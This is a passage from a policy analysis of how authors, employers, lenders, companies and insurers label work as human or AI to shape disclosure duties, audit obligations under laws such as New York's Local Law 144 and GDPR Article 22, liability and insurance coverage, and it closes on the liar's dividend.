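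Authors usually risk little by not disclosing AI use. ICLR (2025) announced that it would reject papers with extensive undisclosed AI use, but only if a senior reviewer found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references. A detector's result was not enough. ICLR (2026) says that its enforcement against authors relied largely on finding references to publications that don't exist. It rejected 779 submissions without review, about 4%, for violations of all kinds. An author who had a chatbot write a whole draft and then checked the references had little to fear, so the threat of punishment alone is unlikely to explain why nearly two-thirds of submissions disclosed some AI use.

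### Concealment, confusion or trivial use

Asked directly, most authors who stay silent say that their use of AI was too minor to mention. *Conducting Eating Disorder Research in the Era of Generative AI* surveyed 110 researchers who used AI, of whom 75 had not disclosed it. They could give several reasons:

| Reason for not disclosing | Share of the 75 |
|---|---|
| The use was too minor | 60% |
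| Disclosure did not seem necessary | 56% |
| Unsure how or where to disclose | 19% |
| The journal, conference or funder did not require it | 17% |
| Worried about how others would see it | 16% |

The respondents are a small group in one field. People who hide something may not admit it in a survey, and "too minor" is the most comfortable answer, so the 16% who admitted to worrying about appearances is more likely to be too low than too high.

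The belief that small uses don't matter is common among people with nothing to hide. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary it was to disclose AI's help with 21 tasks, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Editing a paper for readability scored near the bottom. Drafting parts of a paper, which the usual journal policy most clearly covers, scored just under 3, about the same as writing code. If many researchers think that even drafting only sometimes needs a disclosure, some will break the rule without thinking they are doing anything wrong.

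Confusion is harder to distinguish from this belief, because both can lead an author to disclose nothing. Editors are also unsure which uses require disclosure. Those interviewed for *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* agreed on what a statement should contain, but said that authors often left out basic information or put it in the wrong place. Confusion should also lead some authors to disclose uses they don't have to, and the many who report copy-editing to journals that exempt it may be an example.

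The best evidence for concealment comes from what people choose to disclose. If authors followed a policy that exempts editing, most disclosures would be about generated text. Gray cites an early study in which about 80% of disclosing authors reported proofreading or editing and only 3.5% reported generating text. In a 2025 survey of researchers, 28% had used AI for editing and 8% for a first draft. For every 100 people who used AI for editing, about 29 used it for a first draft in the survey, but only about four reported generating text in the disclosures.

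The gap could mean that authors who generate text with AI don't disclose it or call it editing, as the experiments on trust would predict. However, the disclosures are older than the survey, and drafting with AI may have become more common in between. Researchers who ask for a draft and then discard most of it would also count as drafters in the survey, but they would have good reason to disclose nothing.

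Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) presented stigma as a likely reason for the 0.1% rate. He and Bu did suggest it, alongside unfamiliar policies and unsettled norms, but their data can't distinguish between these explanations. On the evidence so far, researchers probably leave AI editing undisclosed mostly because they consider it trivial. Deliberate concealment is more plausible for AI-generated drafts, but nobody has measured how common it is.

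### An experiment that journals could run

A large publisher could learn much more by randomly assigning authors one of three disclosure forms. The first would ask the usual question about AI use. The second would have authors tick tasks on a list, such as "corrected grammar", "rewrote paragraphs" and "drafted a section". The third would use the same list but promise that editors and reviewers would not see the answers until they had decided on the paper.

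Suppose 6% of the first group disclosed AI use, 20% of the second and 26% of the third. The extra 14 points in the second group would come from authors who had misread the general question or thought their use too trivial to count. The boxes they ticked would show whether the journal's rule had required them to disclose, since someone who ticked only "corrected grammar" may not have needed to. The third group's 6 points above the second would come from authors who had feared the consequences.

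To distinguish confusion about the policy from a belief that the AI use was trivial, the publisher could show authors a few sample cases and ask which ones the policy covers. An author who correctly classifies an AI-rewritten paragraph and has one in the paper isn't confused about that rule. Some authors would still hide their AI use on all three forms. To estimate how many, the publisher could ask a random sample of authors for chat logs or earlier versions of the manuscript, and guarantee that the answers would not affect their papers.

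Publishers are now deciding how much to ask authors about their use of AI. Gray wants every author to make a declaration, even if it says only that they used no tools, because many people who would stay silent will not sign a false statement. The International Science Council's *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (2026) lists whether to require this, and which uses authors should have to disclose, as open questions. However, the preprint of the BMJ Group study, *Authors self-disclosed use of artificial intelligence in research submissions*, concludes that compulsory questions "may have only limited value" and that journals also need ways to detect undisclosed use.

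ICLR has instead changed which uses of AI must be disclosed. Its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, for the 2027 conference, requires a disclosure section and provides a sample statement very similar to one that Mohapatra and Pruthi proposed. Authors must disclose AI's help with hypotheses, proofs, experimental design and translation. Disclosure is only "recommended" for editing a paper or drafting parts of it. An author who lets a chatbot draft the introduction without disclosing it would comply with ICLR's policy but break the rules of most journals.

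## Automated hiring and credit decisions with a human in the process

An employer that ranks job applicants with software can say that the software only advised and a recruiter decided, much as an academic who had a chatbot write a draft can describe the chatbot as an editor. Laws on automated decisions in New York City, the European Union and California all make some duties depend on how much the person contributed to the decision. That contribution can be harder to establish than who wrote a paragraph, because it may be a few seconds of thought that leave no record.

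### How much weight a score carries

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids employers to screen applicants for jobs in the city with an "automated employment decision tool" unless they meet three conditions:

- An independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year.
- The employer has posted a summary of the results on its website.
- The employer has told applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

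The auditor compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. If it advances 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 45% divided by 60%, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, and an employer can keep using a tool with a low one. But federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination, so publishing a poor result may help someone sue the employer. An employer that escapes the law avoids this risk as well as the auditor's fee.

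A tool falls under the law only if the employer uses its score, ranking or recommendation to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". In ordinary English, a score that helps a recruiter choose between applicants might well count as substantial assistance. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, adopted a narrower meaning in its 2023 rules. An employer's use of a tool qualifies only if the employer does one of these things:

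1. It relies on the tool's output alone.
2. It gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
3. It uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement.

Suppose a company rates applicants out of 100 on three criteria and adds up the weighted results. The screening tool's score counts for 40%, experience for 35% and a recruiter's rating for 25%. The tool has the most weight, so the company needs an audit. If the company changes the weights to 35%, 35% and 30%, the tool only ties with experience for the most weight and appears to fall outside the rule.

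The change may not affect who gets the job. Consider one applicant who scores 90 from the tool, 60 for experience and 70 from the recruiter, and another who scores 60, 80 and 80. The first applicant wins by 74.5 to 72 under the old weights and by 73.5 to 73 under the new ones.

A company might be able to change which criterion weighs most without changing how it calculates scores. If the tool counts for 40%, experience for 30% and education for 30%, the tool is the heaviest criterion. If the company lists experience and education together as "background", worth 60%, the tool comes second and every applicant's total stays the same. The city could reject this as a sham, but its rules don't define what counts as one criterion.

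The stated weight can also differ from the actual influence. Suppose the tool's score counts for 30% of the total and the recruiter's rating for 70%. If the tool's scores typically vary by 20 points between applicants and the recruiter's ratings by only 3, because she gives nearly everyone a number in the low seventies, then the tool typically moves the totals by 6 points (0.3 × 20) and the recruiter by about 2 (0.7 × 3). The tool therefore largely determines the ranking, despite its lower weight.

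The rules do cover the common practice of using software to screen applications before anyone reads them. An employer that cuts 1,000 applications to 50 this way has relied on the software's score alone to reject 950 people, and screening counts as an employment decision at any stage. Searching a bank of résumés for people who haven't applied does not count.

The law firm Littler advises employers to consider how they will use a tool's output when working out whether the law applies. This advice reflects the rules accurately, and an employer that actually reduces the software's influence has lawfully restructured its hiring. But two employers with identical software can have different duties because they use its output differently, and only they can see that difference.

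### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 18 of the employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

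These numbers are weak evidence of how many employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not have used such software, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool fell outside the definition. It may also have commissioned an audit and not published it. The students didn't submit applications, so they could not have seen notices that employers sent by email. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds nothing and can't tell whether the employer has violated the law or has nothing to publish.

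Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York, which is a real change in how it hires. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool, so some companies were probably doing more than the law required.

Several companies told applicants on their websites that they did not rely *solely* on automated tools. That alone does not exempt them from the law, which also covers a score that is given more weight than any other criterion. The companies may have been trying to avoid the rule or may have misunderstood it.

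There is better evidence that some employers hid unfavourable audits. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, yet people in the auditing industry interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below that level. Several said that clients with covered tools had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Auditors have a commercial interest in stricter enforcement, but they also see results that outsiders cannot. If their account is right, these employers accepted that the law covered them but withheld results it required them to publish, which is different from relabeling.

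In September 2023, Fleischer-Black could find published audit results from only five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*). By early November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues had collected 44 reports covering 116 audits (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, and cite an industry report that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because tracking software may store applications without scoring them, and a company may use it only for jobs outside New York City.

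*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes employers as having "unfettered discretion" to decide whether the law covers them. This is too strong in principle, because the city can disagree with an employer and seek a penalty, but employers' actual discretion depends on whether the city ever checks.

### What the city checked

The New York State Comptroller audited the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. The department received two complaints about automated hiring tools during the audited period, according to Hoodline (2026).

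The city's telephone helpline was part of the reason. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline referred one caller to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. But even a perfect helpline might not have produced many more complaints, because a rejected applicant rarely knows that software scored her and cannot know how much weight the recruiter gave the score.

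The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as audit quality, auditor independence and where companies had posted the results. The department knew of all 32 because researchers had found their published audits. Neither count therefore covers employers that decided their tools were outside the law and published nothing.

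The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had hardly looked for any. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It did agree to use interviews and demonstrations of hiring tools. These could be valuable, because an inspector who watches a recruiter work through a list of applicants can see whether the recruiter ever opens the low-scoring applications.

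Enforcement may become tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, says that a new commissioner has a larger budget, more staff and a research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among his early priorities. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. A bill introduced in May would create a city AI office with its own complaint portal.

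More inspections would make it riskier to ignore the law, but they would not remove the incentive to adjust the weights. The penalty can reach $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. If an audit costs $25,000 a year (an invented figure), a 5% annual chance of the full penalty would make skipping it unprofitable. But an employer that lowers the tool's weight from 40% to 35%, and actually applies the new weight, spends almost nothing and faces no penalty. In the condition G > c + pF, raising p deters employers that lie about their weights but does not change c for those that alter them.

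### "Solely" automated decisions in Europe

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person can usually demand that a human intervene.

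Europe's data protection authorities said in guidelines adopted in 2018 that companies cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". A lender therefore cannot escape the article by having a clerk press a key, even though a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. As with the EU's later exception for editorial review of AI text, the test is whether the review was real.

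The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied such a test to Uber in April 2023. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud and said its employees had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court found that the employees' part in the decisions was little more than symbolic.

The case is harder when the score comes from a different company. A German woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, to explain her credit score. SCHUFA gave her a general outline and said that it only supplied scores, while its customers made the decisions. If that were a complete answer, nobody would be responsible under Article 22, because SCHUFA's automated calculation would not count as a decision and the bank could say that a person was involved in its decision.

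The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023 by ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The classification therefore depends on how much the score affects the outcome, even when a bank employee signs the refusal letter.

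This test is better than New York's because merging two criteria on a form would not change the result. A bank that turned down 980 of 1,000 applicants with low scores would struggle to argue that the score was one consideration among many. But the Court did not say how strong the link must be, and agreement between score and decision does not prove that staff rubber-stamped the score. Many of those 1,000 applicants may also have had unstable incomes and large debts, and a careful clerk who had never seen the score might have refused most of them too.

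Under the ruling, whether the credit agency's score counts as a decision depends on how each lender uses it, but the agency doesn't see the lenders' files. The agency therefore has a reason to ask lenders for assurances that the score is not decisive, and the lenders have a reason to give them.

A second ruling may make such assurances easier to test. In February 2025 the Court considered the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. It held that such customers are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. A company that wants to keep its method secret must let a court or regulator weigh that interest against the customer's.

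In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a wider package on digital rules. Under the proposal, a company could use a fully automated decision to enter into a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. Fewer lenders would then need a human step. But the word "solely" would stay, so regulators would still have to decide which reviewers count. The United Kingdom put the functional test into statute with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it.

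### California and Colorado

California's privacy regulator finished its rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025. From 1 January 2027, businesses that use the technology for significant decisions, including hiring and lending, must tell people beforehand and in many cases let them opt out. The rules apply when the technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning the business uses its output to decide without human involvement.

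A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision, they analyse it together with any other relevant information, and they have the authority to change the decision. Whatever her job title, a recruiter who approves a list without opening the applications fails the second requirement.

California and New York can therefore reach opposite results about the same recruiter. If a score counts for 60% of the result, but she studies every application closely and sometimes departs from the ranking, her employer falls outside California's rules. The employer still needs an audit in New York, because the score is the heaviest criterion. If the score counts for 30% on paper, but a recruiter accepts whatever ranking appears on the screen, California's rules cover the employer. New York's should too, since the score determines the outcome in practice,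 but an inspector who looked only at the stated weights would miss this.

An earlier California draft also covered technology that was a key factor in a person's decision. The regulator removed that part after businesses objected to the breadth of the rules. Businesses gain more from the exemption under the narrower version, but qualifying for it takes more human involvement than New York's rules require. The exemption doesn't extend to discrimination law. Separate regulations from the state's civil rights agency, in force since October 2025, cover systems that merely "facilitate" a person's employment decision, so an employer cannot avoid them by adding a reviewer.

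Colorado's legislature took a similarly broad approach in its 2024 AI Act. It was to cover AI that was a "substantial factor" in an important decision, such as one about a job or a loan. A factor was substantial if it assisted in making the decision and could alter the outcome. Almost any score that a recruiter reads would meet that description, so a company would gain little by saying that the software only advised.

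Businesses complained that the Act was too broad and expensive to follow. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026 and then, before it took effect, replaced it with a lighter law due to start in January 2027. The replacement applies to technology that materially influences a decision, so having a human reviewer still doesn't automatically exempt a system, though companies will be able to dispute what counts as material.

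### How often reviewers overrule the software

All of these tests depend on being able to tell a real review from a nominal one. The simplest measure is how often reviewers disagree with the software. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could receive. Clerks could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to figures published by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The clerks may have lacked the time or confidence to object, but the same figure could in principle come from careful clerks checking an accurate program.

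Experiments can separate these explanations by giving people advice that is known to be bad. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job candidates with the help of a simulated AI. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when the recommendations showed no racial preference, but when the recommendations favoured one group, participants chose that group up to 90% of the time. In some conditions, the bias affected even people who considered the recommendations poor or unimportant.

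The participants were not making real hiring decisions, so they had less reason to be careful than a recruiter would. But the last finding is a serious problem for New York's rule, which may depend entirely on how much weight an employer says it gives a score. A recruiter could honestly report that she pays little attention to the tool and still follow it most of the time.

Experienced professionals can have this problem too. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 recruiters assess applications with AI tools of different quality. Those with the better tool put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse one. If this is typical, human review will tend to weaken as the software improves, even at a company that set up the review in good faith.

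Requiring reviewers to disagree a minimum number of times would be a mistake. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 companies that had introduced a test for job applicants. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with employees who left sooner. A reviewer could also fake compliance with a quota by overruling a few cases at random.

It matters more which cases reviewers overrule. Because of a technical fault, staff at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania once saw some incorrect risk scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although they did not know about the fault. Staff had other information about each family and evidently used it.

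An employer or inspector could test for the same pattern by adding 20 invented applications, each with an obviously wrong score, to a recruiter's usual pile. If she overrules 2% of the real scores but corrects 16 of the 20 planted ones, her low rate of disagreement is no cause for concern. If she accepts 19 of the 20 planted scores, the software is making the decisions, regardless of how much weight the company officially gives it.

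## Liability, insurance and the claim that AI did it

New York employers can avoid an audit by giving their software a minor part in hiring decisions. A company facing a lawsuit might instead prefer to say that the software acted alone and no employee did anything wrong. The direction of relabeling depends on which category costs less. Suppose a loss costs a company H if a person caused it and A if AI caused it. If H is larger, the company gains H − A by blaming AI. If A is larger, it gains by blaming human error, and if the two are equal, it has no reason to relabel.

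### The airline's chatbot

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about flying to his grandmother's funeral. The chatbot told him he could pay full fare and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, required passengers to apply before they flew, so Air Canada refused the discount. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02 in damages and fees.

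In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, it was the tribunal that described the chatbot as a "separate legal entity", though many accounts attribute the phrase to the airline. According to the passage quoted by Sookman (2024), the airline denied liability for information from any of its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal replied that this "in effect" made the chatbot a legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. Lenczner Slaght (2024), a Canadian law firm, adds that Air Canada was represented by an employee who may not have been a lawyer, and that apparently neither side offered evidence about how the chatbot worked or who had designed it. The case is therefore weak evidence that large companies regard blaming a chatbot as a serious defence.

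If the argument had succeeded, A would have been zero, and every airline would have had a reason to replace its help pages with a chatbot. But the tribunal held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. It then applied the ordinary test for negligent misrepresentation, which another Canadian firm, Lerners, sets out. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and negligently gave him misleading information. He relied on it and lost money. None of these points depends on whether a person or a program wrote the misleading information.

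### A defence that California ruled out in advance

California has written a similar principle into statute. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) acknowledges that no defendant was known to have won with this argument, and cites Moffatt's case as an example of an attempt. The law was still worthwhile because it had few drawbacks and spared injured people from having to litigate the question.

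AB 316 applies only to AI, but it does not create a new reason to relabel. A company that calls its system "ordinary software" to escape the law gains nothing, since it could not blame ordinary software for the harm either. H and A are therefore equal, so G is zero and the condition G > c + pF fails even if relabeling is free and undetectable.

The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because they feared that courts would exclude all evidence about an AI system's role. The enacted text, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. Suppose a property manager uses AI to schedule boiler inspections, the system drops one building from the list, and a tenant is scalded. The manager cannot answer that the AI did it, but still has several possible arguments:

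- **Causation:** the valve failed without warning, so an inspection the week before would have found nothing.
- **Foreseeability:** the system had worked for years, and a reasonable manager would not have expected it to drop a building.
- **Comparative fault:** the software company knew about the bug and told nobody, so it should bear part of the blame.

The argument about foreseeability comes close to the one that California banned, because an expert who testifies that nobody could have predicted what the model did is in effect saying that it acted autonomously. The difference is that the manager must now show that their own conduct was reasonable, for example by proving that someone compared the schedule with a list of buildings. A manager who never checked would have trouble showing this.

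Comparative fault also gives the parties a reason to argue about labels. If a jury assigned the software company 40% of the blame for a $500,000 injury, its share would be $200,000. The manager would call the omission a defect in the product and the software company would call it a failure of supervision, but both labels assign the fault to a business that can pay.

### Europe's rule for all software

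The European Union has gone further by changing what counts as a product. Under its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), software is a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and whether or not it contains AI. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and one of its stated aims is to give people the same protection whatever the technology.

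If a heating controller overheats and causes a fire, the owner of the house must prove that the controller was defective and that the defect caused the fire and the resulting damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The same rule applies whether the controller followed a fixed timetable or a model that learned the household's habits. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, so it is a poor defence to argue that the product learned the behaviour by itself.

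Manufacturers can still avoid liability by proving that the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This standard is stricter than the boiler manager's, because what the company knew is irrelevant. Member states may keep existing rules that deny manufacturers this defence. They may also introduce new ones for specific categories of products, if the public interest justifies them and they are proportionate.

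AI does matter to proof. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for a claimant to prove a defect or its effect, and the claimant shows that the defect or effect is likely, the court must presume it unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The directive gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, but an innovative medical device with no AI could also meet the test. A manufacturer might prefer to describe its system as a simple program, though this would achieve little if its engineers could not explain the system to the judge. The court also presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to.

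The directive may encourage a different kind of relabeling, because it covers software but does not count information as a product. An app that miscalculates an insulin dose is a defective product, but the rules do not cover the content of an e-book, even if it prints the wrong dose. A chatbot that gives the wrong dose in conversation is harder to classify, because it is software whose output is information. Companies with such systems now have a reason to present them as more like books. A disclaimer would not be enough, because under the directive warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

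The directive also covers only certain kinds of harm to individuals, mainly injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data. It would not have helped Moffatt, whose loss was purely financial.

A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have helped with some of those other losses. It covered claims that depend on somebody's fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had led to the AI's output. Like the product directive, it aimed to give people harmed by AI the same protection as people harmed by other technologies, but it did so with rules that applied only to AI.

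The proposal left out cases in which AI only gave advice and a person acted on it. The Commission reasoned that the harm can then be traced to a human act, so causation is no harder to prove than usual. A bank or hospital accused of negligence would have had a reason to say that its software merely advised, as employers do under New York's audit law. The Commission's reasoning is also doubtful when people follow the software almost automatically, as participants in the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues often did.

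The Commission withdrew the AI liability proposal in October 2025 because it saw no foreseeable agreement, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). Relabeling was not among the stated reasons. The withdrawal removed a distinction that defendants could have exploited, but victims also lost help proving their claims, and those with purely financial losses cannot use the product liability directive instead.

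### Insurance policies that exclude AI

Insurers have moved in the opposite direction and made AI a reason not to pay. Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI, so they covered losses involving it by default. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that this worried insurers because one badly calibrated AI system on a production line can pass thousands of defective items before anyone notices, and because insurers have little past data for setting prices.

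In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk that drafts standard policy wording, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability insurance. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. The other two each remove part of that cover. All three apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, which ISO's *Exclusion* (2025) defines as a machine-learning system that can create "content or responses". An insurer might read "responses" broadly and argue that a camera system that outputs "pass" or "fail" on a production line is generative AI, though few engineers would call it that.

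Individual insurers have written broader exclusions for other policies. W.R. Berkley's exclusion for professional liability and directors' liability applies to any actual or alleged use of AI, which it defines as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs (Crawford, 2026, *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies*). Another insurer, Hamilton, has used an exclusion that applies to any claim "in any way involving" generative AI, according to the law blog Policyholder Pulse.

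It is unclear how many businesses have such an exclusion. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) cites a review of state filings that found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-2026. But an insurer can file a form and seldom use it. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that a Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms said in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

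### A consultant's faulty report

Suppose a consultant advises a furniture company on where to build a warehouse. A chatbot drafts 12 pages of her 40-page report, and she reads them and makes a few corrections. A table on one of those pages overstates local demand. The company builds in the wrong town, loses $400,000 and sues her. Defending the case costs another $80,000.

The ISO exclusions would not matter here, because they apply to injury and property damage and her client has lost only money. She would claim on her professional liability policy, which has a $20,000 deductible. If the policy covers the claim, she pays $20,000 and the insurer pays $460,000. If an AI exclusion applies, she pays the whole $480,000. The insurer therefore pays the $460,000 if the faulty report counts as human work, and she pays it if the report counts as AI's.

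The consultant and the insurer can both make their case without lying. The consultant can say that her client paid for her judgement, that she signed the report and that her mistake was failing to check a table. The insurer can say that the table would not have existed without the chatbot. Human error and AI error both caused the loss, but only one of them determines coverage under the policy.

The wording affects how strong each argument is:

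| Where the mistake was | Exclusion for claims "arising out of" generative AI | Exclusion for claims "in any way involving" it |
|---|---|---|
| In a table the chatbot drafted and she approved | Probably applies | Almost certainly applies |
| In her own spreadsheet, while the chatbot wrote only the introduction | Probably does not apply | The insurer has an argument |
| In her own paragraph, after the chatbot corrected its grammar | Applies only if the correction helped cause the mistake | The insurer has an argument |

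Crawford notes that American courts read "arising out of" broadly, as requiring only some causal connection, but interpret exclusions narrowly and against the insurer. In his example, an email program suggests a reply that contains a costly typo. Most people would blame the employee who failed to proofread it, but a broad exclusion might leave the employer without cover.

Even if the consultant's policy didn't have the exclusion, her insurer might still dispute the claim. Crawford warns that an insurer may say a professional who passed on unchecked AI output never performed a "professional service". The consultant would then need notes or earlier drafts to show that she had reviewed the chatbot's pages. If her policy did have the exclusion, the same records could hurt her claim, because they would prove that she had used a chatbot.

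She also has reasons to tell different people different stories. She might try to reduce her share of the blame by claiming that the chatbot's developer sold her a faulty tool, but her insurer could use any court document in which she says so against her. Her client has a similar problem, because if the consultant cannot afford $400,000, the client will collect the full amount only if the insurer pays. Some exclusions apply to "alleged" use of AI, so the client's lawyers may prefer to leave the chatbot out of their complaint. Both sides of the lawsuit would then benefit from calling the report human work.

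A separate AI policy could reverse the consultant's preference. The specialist insurer Testudo designed one that covers a third party's financial losses from errors in AI output, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. If she had such a policy with a limit of $1 million, and her ordinary policy paid at most $250,000, she would want the table to count as AI's work. Each insurer would prefer that the other paid. If the two policies defined AI differently, neither might cover her.

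As of early December 2026, no court appears to have interpreted any of the new exclusions. In July, Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that there was no leading case yet. She expected the first disputes to be over professional and directors' liability, where the wording is broadest. Insurers may already be contesting claims that settle before a court rules. If the consultant and her insurer each thought they had an even chance in court, for example, they might settle for about $230,000, and the public would never hear of it.

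Insurers could reduce these disputes by basing coverage on risk rather than on who or what wrote the work. A policy might cover a report only if a qualified person had checked its figures. This functional test would cause disputes of its own, but it would encourage the consultant to check the table, whereas an AI exclusion mainly encourages her to keep quiet about the chatbot. The test would not solve the problem Lyons describes, in which one faulty system produces thousands of claims at once. A limit on the total payout for claims with a common cause would address that more directly.

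### Calling real evidence fake

A consultant may conceal her use of AI to keep her insurance, but a politician caught on tape may falsely claim that AI made the recording. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit of such a claim the liar's dividend. As the public learns that convincing fakes exist, genuine evidence becomes easier to dismiss as fake.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested this in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, published as *The Liar's Dividend* in the *American Political Science Review*. Participants read a text report or watched a video about a real scandal involving a politician. Some then saw an invented response in which the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation. In one version, the politician argued that nobody can tell what is real any more, and in another, the politician tried to rally supporters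 by blaming political opponents for the story. Other participants saw no response, or an alternative such as an apology.

Both versions of the false claim raised support for the politician across party lines when the evidence was text, and they worked better than silence or an apology. They were largely ineffective against video. The claims did not reduce general trust in the media, so a loss of that trust does not explain the politician's gain in support.

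The difference between text and video may not last. Schiff and colleagues collected their data between 2020 and 2022, when few people had seen a convincing AI-generated video. By 2026 anyone could make one in minutes, and claiming that a video was fake had become much more plausible. Participants also saw one claim and answered questions straight away, whereas in a real scandal journalists would examine the recording and opponents would reply.

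Other research suggests that people do not always believe real video. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow found in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022) that warning people about deepfakes made them more likely to disbelieve genuine political videos but no better at spotting fakes. Twomey and colleagues (2023) studied Twitter posts about the war in Ukraine and found users dismissing real footage as deepfakes. Neither study tested a politician's denial, but both suggest that an audience that expects fakes will be easier to persuade that a real video is fake.

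Politicians and companies have tried the strategy in practice:

- In April 2023 audio clips appeared in which Palanivel Thiagarajan, the finance minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, seemed to accuse members of his own party of corruption. He called them machine-generated. Experts consulted by the news site Rest of World were unsure about the first clip but judged the second authentic. He lost the finance ministry the following month.
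- Also in 2023, a family suing Tesla over a fatal crash wanted to question Elon Musk about recorded remarks on the safety of its driver-assistance system. Tesla's lawyers would not confirm that the recordings were genuine, because famous people are often the subject of deepfakes. The judge called the argument deeply troubling and tentatively ordered Musk to testify.
- In September 2025 President Trump said that a video of objects falling from a White House window was probably AI-generated, although his own staff had already told reporters that it showed a contractor at work. He added that if something really bad happened, he might have to blame AI.

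These incidents show that people make such claims, but not that the claims succeed. The Tesla judge saw that accepting the argument would let any famous person disown their recorded statements. A court can also put the speaker under oath, which voters cannot do. A signed record from the camera could help voters in some cases, but most genuine recordings don't have one.

### Selling human work as AI

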